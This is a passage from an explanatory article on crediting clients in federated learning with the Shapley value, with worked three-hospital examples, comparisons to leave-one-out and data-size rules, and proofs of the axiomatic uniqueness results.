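# The Shapley value for crediting clients in federated learning: exact computation, its cost, and the approximations used

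## What has to be divided when clients train a model together?

Federated learning lets several data holders, called clients, train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. Because the clients produce the model jointly, someone has to work out how much each contributed if the model earns money or if some clients bore more of the cost than others. Researchers mostly use the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from cooperative game theory. It credits a client with its average effect on the model over all the groups of other clients it could have joined. The number of such groups doubles with each new client, so applying the rule exactly takes a lot of computation.

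Medicine is the usual example. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains that patient records are spread across many health systems, and that cost, privacy and regulation keep those systems from merging them. A single hospital may have too few cases to train a good model, even when twenty hospitals together have plenty.

### One round of federated averaging

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term federated learning and proposed an algorithm for it, federated averaging (FedAvg). In *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*, Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025) still described FedAvg as the most widely used federated learning algorithm.

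Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server sends the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), to the clients taking part. Each client then trains that model on its own data for one or more passes, adjusting the parameters in small steps to reduce the error on its own examples, and sends the result back. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples:

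$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s model after local training in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, $n$ is the total number of examples across the $K$ clients taking part, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared model, which starts the next round.

Suppose three hospitals hold 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 records, so their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The server sends out a model in which one parameter equals 2.0, and the hospitals return 2.4, 1.8 and 3.0. The new value is 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 2.34. The server can also compute it from the changes, +0.4, −0.2 and +1.0, by adding their weighted sum to the old value, which gives 2.0 + 0.34 = 2.34. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) writes the algorithm in this second form and calls each client's change its update. This form matters for credit because,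 in ordinary training, the server sees a client's data only through its updates.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always give a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged their parameters. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training data than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this effect by starting every round with the same model on all clients.

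The clients' datasets usually differ in both size and kind. A children's hospital and a cancer centre, for example, see different patients. Such data are non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples do not all come from one common distribution. This is a large part of why credit can't be assigned simply by counting records. If the data were IID, a thousand records from one client would be worth about as much as a thousand from another.

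### A few organisations or very many devices

McMahan and colleagues at Google designed the method for mobile phones. Companies and hospitals adopted it later, and the two uses have little in common beyond the algorithm. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) named the use on phones cross-device and the use among organizations cross-silo.

In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, up to ten billion of them, and a typical round uses between 50 and 5,000. The server has no identifiers for individual devices, most devices take part in a given training task only once, and the operator expects 5% or more of them to drop out during a round. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them. The server can identify each one, they are almost always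 available, and each can take part in every round. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the same range for cross-silo clients and says each is expected to stay throughout training.

Credit matters mostly in the cross-silo setting, where the clients are organisations such as banks. A phone that joined one round out of several thousand, and that the server cannot identify afterwards, has no noticeable share to claim and no easy way to claim it. A bank has staff and computing costs to justify, and the other participants may be its competitors. Avent and colleagues describe the resulting free-rider problem, in which a client may fear that its data will improve a model that rivals receive in full after contributing much less. They mention two rewards that could address this, money and versions of the model whose quality matches each client's contribution.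 They also point out that a federation that sells its model must divide the earnings so that data owners don't leave. Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026), in *FedRandom*, also expect reward sharing mainly in cross-silo federations, and Wei and colleagues argue that organisations hold back their best data unless someone can value that data fairly.

The party that values each client's contribution cannot look at the data, because clients train this way to keep their data private. It has to rely on what the clients report about themselves or on how well the resulting models perform.

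### Coalitions, utility and the test set

A coalition is any subset of the clients, including the empty set and the full set, so three clients form eight coalitions. The utility of a coalition S, written U(S), is the performance score of the model obtained from that coalition. The server computes this score on a test set, a collection of examples that no client should have trained on. The score is usually accuracy, the fraction of examples the model classifies correctly. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives negative loss as the other common choice; loss measures the model's error, and the minus sign makes a higher score better. Liu and colleagues define the coalition's model as the one trained from scratch with only the members of S, though methods that need less computation rebuild it from updates that clients have already sent.

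The Shapley value can also measure the value of single data points. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) use it to score individual patients' records. In federated learning, each player, the game theory term for a participant with a share to claim, is a client's whole dataset.

A client's share depends on these choices. Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. They consider this reasonable, because a record that helps to predict heart disease may not help with another diagnosis. The dependence on the test set is more awkward, because a hospital will look valuable if the test patients resemble its own. Research on cross-silo credit often avoids this problem by assumption. For example, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) assume in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* that an external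 test set representing the overall population is available.

Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, measured how much the test examples can affect Shapley values. They kept the training data and the model fixed, added random noise to the inputs of the test examples, and recomputed the Shapley value of every training point. The values shrank towards zero and fewer of them were positive, both on artificial data and on real data about credit-card defaults. The experiments used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an example by looking at the most similar training points, and valued single points rather than clients, so the results don't estimate the effect on a dozen hospitals training a neural network. But clients who will be paid according to U have good reason to agree on the test set before training starts.

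### Three clients and 0.86 to share

Wei and colleagues give a small example with three clients, which they picture as hospitals. These are the utilities of its eight coalitions, measured as accuracy:

| Coalition S | U(S) |
|---|---|
| no client | 0.10 |
| {1} | 0.50 |
| {2} | 0.70 |
| {3} | 0.60 |
| {1, 2} | 0.80 |
| {1, 3} | 0.90 |
| {2, 3} | 0.90 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.96 |

The empty coalition's model is untrained and scores 0.10, as random guessing would on a task with ten equally common classes. No client can take credit for that score. The full coalition's model scores 0.96, so the amount to divide among the clients is 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86.

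The gains do not simply add up. Client 2 raises the accuracy by 0.60 if it starts from the untrained model, by 0.30 if client 1 or client 3 is already there, and by 0.06 if both are. Each of these differences is a marginal contribution, the change in utility when a client i joins a coalition S, or U(S with i) minus U(S). They shrink because the model learns some of the same things from each hospital's data, and because an accuracy of 0.90 leaves little room for improvement. Nothing in the table singles out one of the three figures as client 2's real contribution.

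**Gain when alone** credits each client with what it achieves by itself, U({i}) − U(no client). This gives 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50 for clients 1, 2 and 3. The rule requires only one model per client, but the scores add up to 1.50 when there is only 0.86 to share, because it counts twice whatever two hospitals can both teach the model. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) lists a similar rule, which uses U({i}) itself as the score, and says its main limitation is that it ignores marginal contributions. Gain when alone also undervalues specialists. A hospital that treats only one rare disease would train a poor general model alone, yet it may supply what the others lack. Liu and colleagues make this point about any scheme that judges clients individually, noting that with non-IID data, a participant with complementary knowledge tends to be worth more than one whose knowledge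 resembles everyone else's.

**Leave-one-out** scoring instead credits client i with the utility lost when it is removed from the full set, U(all) − U(all without i). Clients 1, 2 and 3 then score 0.06, 0.06 and 0.16. Client 2, which performs best alone, ties for last, and client 3 comes first. The scores add up to 0.28, which leaves 0.58 of the 0.86 unassigned.

Leave-one-out scores can undercount what clients contribute. Suppose two hospitals hold identical copies of client 1's data, and the second copy does not improve the model. Either hospital can leave without any loss, so each gets a leave-one-out score of zero, although together they raised the accuracy from 0.10 to 0.50. Scoring each by its gain when training alone would give them 0.40 each, twice the total to be shared. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) makes the general objection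 that leave-one-out overlooks the interactions between clients' datasets. Ghorbani and Zou saw the consequences when they used several scores to find individual training examples with wrong labels, checking the lowest-scoring examples first. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but for the two other models they tried, it was about as good as checking examples at random.

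Leave-one-out is still used partly because clients can compute it under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that many federations use so that the server sees only the sum of the updates. The server cannot work out what the model would be without client 1, but client 1 can, by subtracting its own update from the new shared model. It can also add its update to the old model to find its gain when alone. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, who call leave-one-out a crude approximation of the Shapley value, note that each client must then compute and report its own score, and that a selfish client will report a high one.

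**Data size.** The last option is to divide the 0.86 in proportion to each client's number of examples, which the server already has because federated averaging uses it as a weight. This requires no test set or extra models. Wei and colleagues' example does not include dataset sizes, but with the 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 records from the averaging example above, client 1 would get 0.43, client 2 about 0.26 and client 3 about 0.17.

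Division by size gives client 1 the largest share although its model is the worst of the three, because a count of records does not measure their quality. Adding records can even make the joint model worse. When Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 health centres that had supplied patient data to UK Biobank, a large British medical database, one of them, Nottingham, received a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, which division by size can never produce. They suspect that its patients were unusual. Age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the full data, but in Nottingham the ages of patients with and without a later diagnosis did not differ significantly.

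Clients also report their own record counts and can misstate them. If client 3 reports 6,000 records instead of 2,000, its share rises from 0.17 to 0.37. The false count also distorts the model, because it sets the client's weight in the average. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 clients, with ten active in each round and one that always tripled its reported size. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of federated averaging fell by 2.58%, and three other training algorithms lost between 3.2% and 3.79%. Wu and colleagues propose a way for the server to estimate a client's true size from its update, but they leave data quality to future work.

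Dataset size is still a sensible measure of contribution when the clients' data are of similar quality and clients report honestly. Geimer and colleagues, following earlier studies, treat size as the true contribution and check other scores against it. This is easier to defend for their simulated clients, which all hold pieces of the same public image collections, than it would be for real hospitals.

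To compare the rules as ways of paying people, one can scale each set of scores so that it adds up to 0.86, apart from rounding:

| | Gain when alone | Leave-one-out | Data size (supposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Client 2 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Client 3 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

A different client comes first in each column, and client 3 would earn almost three times as much under leave-one-out as under data size. Each hospital could defend the rule that favors it. Client 1 contributed half the records, client 2 trained the best model on its own, and removing client 3 would harm the joint model most. To choose a rule, they need a reason that all three would accept.

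## Why is the Shapley value regarded as the fair way to credit clients?

Gain when alone measures the utility a client adds if it joins first, and leave-one-out measures what it adds if it joins last. Three hospitals cannot all be first or all be last, which is why neither rule's scores add up to the 0.86 there is to share. The Shapley value is the utility a client adds to those that joined before it, averaged over every possible joining order.

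### The average over joining orders

Take the order 1, 2, 3. Client 1 starts from the untrained model and raises the accuracy from 0.10 to 0.50, so it gets 0.40. Client 2 then raises it to 0.80 and gets 0.30, and client 3 raises it to 0.96 and gets 0.16. Three clients can join in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and the utilities in the example from Wei and colleagues determine the credit in each:

| Joining order | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum |
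|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

Every row adds up to 0.86 because the clients together take the model from 0.10 to 0.96, whatever order they join in. The averages therefore also add up to 0.86.

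The orders in which clients join are imaginary, since in cross-silo training all the hospitals usually take part in every round and none joins first. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) suggest picturing someone who collects people's data in a random order and credits each person with the value their data add to what has already been collected. The Shapley value is the credit a person can expect before knowing their place in the order.

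For n clients the definition is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - U(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

where $\phi_i$ is client i's Shapley value, the sum runs over all n! joining orders π, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of clients ahead of i in the order π.

### The same value as a sum over coalitions

Client 1's column contains 0.40 twice and 0.06 twice because a client's marginal contribution depends on which clients have already joined, not on the order in which they joined. For example, client 1 adds 0.06 to the pair of clients 2 and 3 whichever of them joined first.

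This makes it possible to group the orders by the coalition S that stands ahead of client i. The members of S can line up in |S|! ways, where |S| is their number. Client i comes next, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 clients can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Multiplying the two counts gives the number of orders with exactly S ahead of i, and dividing by n! gives $p_S$, the weight of S in the average:

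$$p_S=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} p_S\,\Big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\Big]$$

Here N is the set of all clients, and the sum is over every coalition without client i. With three clients, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single client and 1/3 for the pair. Client 1's value is then 0.40/3 + 0.10/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.06/3 = 0.22, as before.

Wei and colleagues write the weight as one divided by n times the number of coalitions of that size, which is the same number and easier to interpret. One averages client i's marginal contributions within each coalition size, then averages the results over the n sizes. For client 1 the three averages are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.06, and their mean is 0.22. Each size counts equally however many coalitions it contains. With ten clients, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10 to itself, while the 126 coalitions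 of four other clients share another 1/10 between them. (Wei and colleagues also give an equivalent formula that compares each coalition with the clients left outside it, which is useful for saving computation.)

The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 for voting, is a simpler rule that gives every coalition the same weight. *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) presents it alongside the Shapley value. For the three hospitals, the Banzhaf values are 0.215, 0.315 and 0.315. These are close to the Shapley values, but they add up to 0.845, which leaves 0.015 of the gain uncredited.

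### Why clients 2 and 3 tie

Client 2 trains the best model alone, and removing client 3 would hurt the joint model most, yet both get a Shapley value of 0.32. This is what each client adds, averaged over the three positions in which it can join. Client 2 adds 0.60 when it joins first, 0.30 on average when it joins second and 0.06 when it joins last. Client 3 adds 0.50, 0.30 and 0.16. Client 2's lead of 0.10 when joining first cancels client 3's lead of 0.10 when joining last.

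Clients 1 and 2 had the same leave-one-out score of 0.06, but their Shapley values differ by 0.10 because client 2 would be worth much more than client 1 if fewer hospitals had taken part.

Client 2 could still object that the first position should carry more weight, because a hospital that can train a good model by itself deserves more credit. The usual reply is that a different weighting would violate at least one of four conditions that the hospitals should all accept.

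### Four axioms

Game theorists call such conditions axioms and state them for any game, meaning a set of players and a function v that assigns a number to every coalition. By convention, the empty coalition gets zero. For clients, v(S) = U(S) − U(∅), the gain over the untrained model, where U(∅) is 0.10 in the example. Subtracting 0.10 from every coalition's utility does not change any marginal contribution.

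Efficiency means that the scores add up to the whole gain:

$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v) = v(N)$$

Under the efficiency axiom, the hospitals' shares add up to exactly 0.86. Serrano (2007) remarks in *Cooperative Games* that the name is slightly misleading, because the axiom does not imply that forming the full coalition is best. A federation can satisfy it even when one client's data make the joint model worse.

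Symmetry means that two clients who add the same utility to every coalition get the same score:

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S\cup\{j\})\ \text{for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}\ \Rightarrow\ \phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$$

A famous hospital and an obscure one with identical records are therefore worth the same.

The null player axiom gives nothing to a client whose arrival never changes the utility:

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S)\ \text{for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\ \Rightarrow\ \phi_i(v)=0$$

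Some writers prefer a slightly stronger version, the dummy axiom, under which a client that adds the same amount to every coalition receives that amount.

Additivity concerns two utility functions, v and w, over the same clients:

$$\phi_i(v+w) = \phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$$

Ghorbani and Zou justify additivity by the way engineers test models. The total loss on a test set is a sum over test examples, so a client's value for the whole set should be the sum of its values for the individual examples. Wei and colleagues also argue that additivity is practical, because a federation that acquires new test data can keep the old scores and add the new ones to them. This works directly for summed losses or counts of correct answers. Accuracy is a proportion, so the federation has to weight each set of scores by the size of its test set, which the Shapley formula also allows.

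The average over joining orders satisfies all four properties. The rows of the six-order table showed efficiency. A null player contributes zero in every order, so its average is zero. Additivity holds because a marginal contribution under v + w is the sum of the marginal contributions under v and w. For symmetry, swapping two interchangeable clients i and j in any order gives j what i earned in the original order, so they earn the same over all the orders.

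Game theorists don't find the Shapley value's four axioms equally compelling. Endriss calls the case for three of them convincing but expects some people to disagree with the fourth, additivity. Serrano describes additivity as a mathematical property that mostly keeps the computation simple. Additivity is easier to defend for clients than for players in general, because test losses are additive.

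### Why only one rule satisfies all four

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. His proof breaks a complicated game into simple ones in which the fair division is obvious. Endriss gives a compact version of the proof, and the three-hospital example is enough to follow it.

The simple games are unanimity games. For a coalition T, the unanimity game $u_T$ is worth 1 to any coalition that includes all of T and 0 to any other, as when a set of keys opens a safe only if every key is there. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games:

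$$v = \sum_{T\neq\emptyset} c_T\,u_T, \qquad c_T = v(T) - \sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subsetneq T} c_R$$

The weights $c_T$ can be computed from the smallest coalitions up. Each single client's weight is its gain alone, which is 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50 for clients 1, 2 and 3. Clients 1 and 2 together gain 0.70, but their separate weights add up to 1.00, so the weight of {1, 2} is −0.30, the overlap between what the two hospitals teach the model. The same calculation gives −0.10 for {1, 3} and −0.30 for {2, 3}. The full coalition gains 0.86 and the other six weights add up to 0.80, so its weight is 0.06. The weights are unique because each one is fixed by the coalition's gain and the weights already computed.

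In one of these pieces alone, the game $c_T u_T$, clients outside $T$ never change the worth, so they get zero by the null player axiom. Clients inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry. These shares add up to $c_T$ by efficiency, so each member of $T$ must get $c_T/|T|$.

By additivity, a client's score in the real game is the sum of its shares in the pieces:

| Coalition T | Weight | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
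|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.40 | 0.40 | | |
| {2} | 0.60 | | 0.60 | |
| {3} | 0.50 | | | 0.50 |
| {1, 2} | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 | |
| {1, 3} | −0.10 | −0.05 | | −0.05 |
| {2, 3} | −0.30 | | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The axioms determine every entry in the table, so any rule that satisfies them produces these scores. Averaging over joining orders satisfies the axioms, so it is the only rule that does. In the table, each client's score equals what it achieves alone minus half of each of its pairwise overlaps with other clients.

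A hospital might object that the argument applies the axioms to hypothetical games, such as one in which clients 1 and 2 together lower accuracy by 0.30 and no other client has any effect. Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the value is still unique even if a hospital accepts the axioms only for the actual game, the games in which some of its players drop out, and sums and differences of these. The sums and differences are still artificial, but the hospital no longer has to accept the axioms for every conceivable game.

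### Which axiom each simpler rule breaks

Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but it breaks efficiency because its scores add up to 0.28, less than the total gain. Crediting each client with its gain when alone also breaks only efficiency, because those scores add up to 1.50, more than the total gain.

Rescaling the leave-one-out scores makes them add up to the right total but sacrifices additivity. Suppose there are two clients and two small test sets. On test set A, neither client's model gets any answers right alone, and the joint model gets 10 right. On test set B, client 1 gets 10 right alone and client 2 adds nothing. Rescaling credits the clients with 5 and 5 on A and 10 and 0 on B, for totals of 15 and 5. If the server merges the test sets before scoring, the joint model gets 20 right, client 1 alone gets 10 and client 2 alone gets none. The leave-one-out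 scores are then 20 and 10, which rescale to 13.3 and 6.7. Client 2 gets more credit only because the server scored the same answers together. The Shapley values are 15 and 5 either way. Rescaling is also impossible when all the scores are zero, as they are for hospitals that hold identical data.

Dividing credit by data size satisfies efficiency and additivity but breaks the null player axiom, because a client with useless records still gets credit for them. It also breaks symmetry, because two clients with the same effect on every model can hold different numbers of records. *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) lists equal division of the profit among the widely used rules, alongside data size, leave-one-out and the Shapley value. Equal division breaks only the null player axiom. Crediting clients with their marginal contributions in one fixed order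 breaks only symmetry. If two hospitals have identical data and the second copy is worth less, the hospital earlier in the order gets more credit.

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when alone | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out, rescaled | yes, unless all scores are zero | yes | yes | no |
| Data size | yes | no | no | yes |
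| Equal division | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One fixed joining order | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf value | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table also shows that none of the axioms is redundant, because for each one there is a rule that breaks it but satisfies the other three.

Efficiency deserves particular attention, because machine-learning papers sometimes leave it out. Ghorbani and Zou require only the other three conditions, and they state that any valuation meeting them must equal

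$$\phi_i = C\,(a_0+a_1+\dots+a_{n-1})$$

where $a_k$ is client i's average marginal contribution to the coalitions of k other clients and C is an arbitrary constant. With C = 1 the three hospitals would score 0.66, 0.96 and 0.96. Only C = 1/n makes the scores add up to 0.86, so the total is open even if one accepts their result.

They state the result too strongly. They reject leave-one-out for failing their three conditions, but it meets all of them, and so does the Banzhaf value. Neither is a constant multiple of the Shapley value. Wei and colleagues list the same three properties when they define the valuation problem. These properties are good reasons to reject division by data size, but the argument against leave-one-out needs efficiency. Efficiency may not matter much to someone who only wants to rank data points or find bad ones, but it is hard to do without when hospitals are dividing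 a sum of money.

### Shapley's paper and Young's alternative

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley tried to determine what having to play a given game is worth to a player. Fairness was not his main concern, and he was not thinking about credit for data. Game theory assumed that players could evaluate every prospect, including the prospect of playing another game, so without such a value the theory could handle only simple situations. He took three assumptions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of the field: players can transfer utility to one another, they cooperate, and the worth of each coalition describes the game adequately.

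Shapley used three axioms where later writers use four. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists his three as efficiency, symmetry and linearity (here, additivity). His efficiency axiom also covers the null-player axiom that later writers state separately. It requires the members of any carrier, a set of players who account for all the worth in the game, to divide that worth completely. The full set of clients is always a carrier, which gives ordinary efficiency. If client i is a null player, the set without i is also a carrier, so the other clients share all the worth and i gets zero.

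These axioms don't involve averages or joining orders, and only the null player condition involves marginal contributions. Serrano finds it surprising that the axioms lead to marginal contributions at all.

Peyton Young turned the argument around. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, which he followed with a journal article in 1985, kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the null player axiom and additivity with a single condition, strong monotonicity. For two games v and w on the same players,

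$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ \ge\ w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\ \text{for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\ \Rightarrow\ \phi_i(v)\ge\phi_i(w)$$

If a hospital corrects its records and then adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before, its score must not fall. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that guarantees this.

The first step of the proof is that a client with the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same score in both, because the condition's inequality then holds in both directions. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every client zero. A null player's marginal contributions are all zero, as they are in that game, so its score must be zero too. The null player axiom therefore follows from the other conditions and doesn't need to be assumed.

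The rest is an induction on the number of unanimity games needed to write v. Suppose the result holds for games with fewer pieces, and take a client i that is missing from some coalition T in the list. Removing the piece $c_T u_T$ does not affect i's marginal contributions, so i's score in v equals its score in a game with one piece fewer, which is the Shapley value. The clients left over belong to every T in the list. Any coalition that lacks one of them is worth zero, so they are interchangeable and, by symmetry, get equal scores. Efficiency then fixes the amount, because everyone else's score is already known. (Young's own proof is longer because he considered only games in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. The accuracy example is not one of them, since clients 1 and 2 gain 0.40 and 0.60 separately and only 0.70 together.)

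For a federation, Young's condition is arguably easier to accept than additivity, because it ties a client's credit to that client's own contributions. Rescaled leave-one-out violates it on the test sets above. On both set A and the merged set, client 2 adds nothing alone and 10 correct answers to client 1's model. Yet the method credits client 2 with 5 on set A and 6.7 on the merged set, and the extra 1.7 comes from client 1's improvement.

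In 1989, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed how to obtain the Shapley value from leave-one-out scores. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that economists have long favoured paying people their marginal contributions, but that these payments generally don't add up to the total worth. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore give each coalition a second number, its potential P, chosen so that leave-one-out scores computed on P always add up to the coalition's worth. The empty coalition has potential 0, and clients 1, 2 and 3 alone have 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50. For clients 1 and 2 together, (P − 0.60) + (P − 0.40) must equal 0.70, so P = 0.85. The pair {1, 3} also has 0.85, {2, 3} has 0.95, and all three have 1.17. Removing client 1 from the full set lowers the potential by 1.17 − 0.95 = 0.22, and removing client 2 or client 3 lowers it by 0.32, so the clients' Shapley values are 0.22,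 0.32 and 0.32. The calculation uses only the eight coalitions of the actual federation, with no hypothetical games.

In Roger Myerson's version, as given in the lecture notes *The Shapley value*, what client i gains or loses from client j's presence must equal what j gains or loses from i's. Only the Shapley value satisfies this for every pair. Without client 2, client 1 would share 0.80 with client 3 and get 0.35, which is 0.13 more than it gets with client 2 present. Without client 1, client 2 would get 0.45 instead of 0.32, also a difference of 0.13.

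### From game theory to federated clients

Economists and political scientists used the Shapley value long before anyone applied it to data. Serrano uses it to measure power in a parliament of 100 seats, where one party holds 35 and five others hold 13 each. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it joins third or fourth of the six, so its share of the power is one third. In machine learning, researchers first used the value to choose features, the input variables of a model.

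Two 2019 papers applied the Shapley value to training data. Ghorbani and Zou called their version data Shapley and let a player be either one example or a set of examples, such as a federated client's data. Jia and colleagues were building a system with a large American hospital in which patients submit parts of their medical records and analysts pay to train models on them, and they needed a way to divide the payment among the patients. Earlier work on the value of personal data had used utility functions simple enough to solve with a formula. Jia and colleagues wanted to use the measured performance of a trained model instead, and most of their paper is about reducing the computation this requires.

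Song and colleagues then applied the idea to federated learning under the name contribution index, according to *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021). In *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020), Wang, Rausch and colleagues argued that the original definition is a poor fit for federated learning because it requires a model for every subset of clients, which adds a great deal of communication, and because it ignores the order in which data enter the training, even though clients may take part in different rounds. Their federated Shapley value takes the order into account without extra communication. It is the first form of the round-by-round value, which adds up Shapley values computed separately in each training round. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* objected that this version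 can itself be unfair to clients.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, sort the uses of the Shapley value with data into pricing, selecting data, weighting and explaining results. In federated learning, it can be used both to pay clients and to set the weight of each client's model in the average. Wei and colleagues call it the standard measure of data value in the field, and *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) gives the uniqueness theorem as the reason researchers consider it ideal. The theorem covers only the exact value, and Wei and colleagues warn that large approximation errors can undermine the fairness properties for which people chose the rule.

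## What do the axioms guarantee, and what do they leave out, when the players are datasets?

The uniqueness theorem holds for any function that gives each coalition a number. For hospitals, the players are datasets and the numbers are test scores of models. Shapley's axioms do not cover what happens when owners copy their datasets, split them or take them elsewhere.

### Efficiency divides accuracy, not money

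Under efficiency, the three hospitals' Shapley values add up to 0.86, the total gain in accuracy. Suppose a buyer pays €100,000 for the joint model. The obvious rule divides the money in proportion to the Shapley values, which gives client 1 about €25,600 and clients 2 and 3 about €37,200 each. None of the four axioms supplies this rule. If a client's value is negative, like Nottingham's in the UK Biobank example, either that client has to pay in, or it gets nothing and the others' shares have to shrink to fit the total.

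The hospitals could instead use money as the utility from the start. Suppose the buyer pays nothing for a model with accuracy below 0.85. Clients 1 and 2 together reach only 0.80, so a coalition can earn the money only if it contains client 3 and at least one other client. Client 3's arrival brings in the money in four of the six joining orders, so its Shapley value is about €66,700, and clients 1 and 2 get about €16,700 each.

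Client 2 earns more than twice as much when the division is based on accuracy as when it is based on revenue, although both divisions use a Shapley value that satisfies all four axioms. Revenue is arguably the better thing to divide, but the hospitals would have to guess what a buyer would have paid for six models they never offered for sale.

### Additivity depends on the score

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, illustrate additivity with two test sets, scored by a standard measure of loss. They state that the Shapley values on the pooled data equal the sum of the values on each set. This is right if the loss is a total over examples. It is wrong for accuracy, which is an average:

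- On test set A, with 100 cases, a client's Shapley value is 30 correct answers, or 0.30 in accuracy.
- On test set B, with 900 cases, its value is 90 correct answers, or 0.10 in accuracy.

On the pooled set, its value is 120 correct answers out of 1,000, or 0.12, rather than 0.40, the unweighted sum of the two accuracies. Weighting each accuracy by its set's share of the 1,000 answers gives 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.12.

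This repair doesn't work for some scores, such as macro F1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, prefer macro F1 to accuracy when some classes are much rarer than others, as with a rare disease. For each class, F1 is twice the number of correctly identified cases, divided by the number the model assigned to the class plus the number that belong to it. The number assigned changes from model to model, so no fixed weights turn the values on two test sets into the value on the pooled set. A federation that scores by F1 therefore has to recompute the values from scratch when it gets new test data.

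### Symmetry rewards a client for registering twice

If two clients have identical data, either can train a model that gains 0.80, and the second copy adds nothing, then by symmetry and efficiency each gets 0.40. If one of them registers under a second name, there are three interchangeable players with 0.267 each. The client with two names now collects 0.533, and the other drops to 0.267, although neither its data nor the joint model has changed. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives the same example with sellers of data, whose shares go from a half each to two thirds and one third. A client that registers under m names gets m/(m + 1) of the total.

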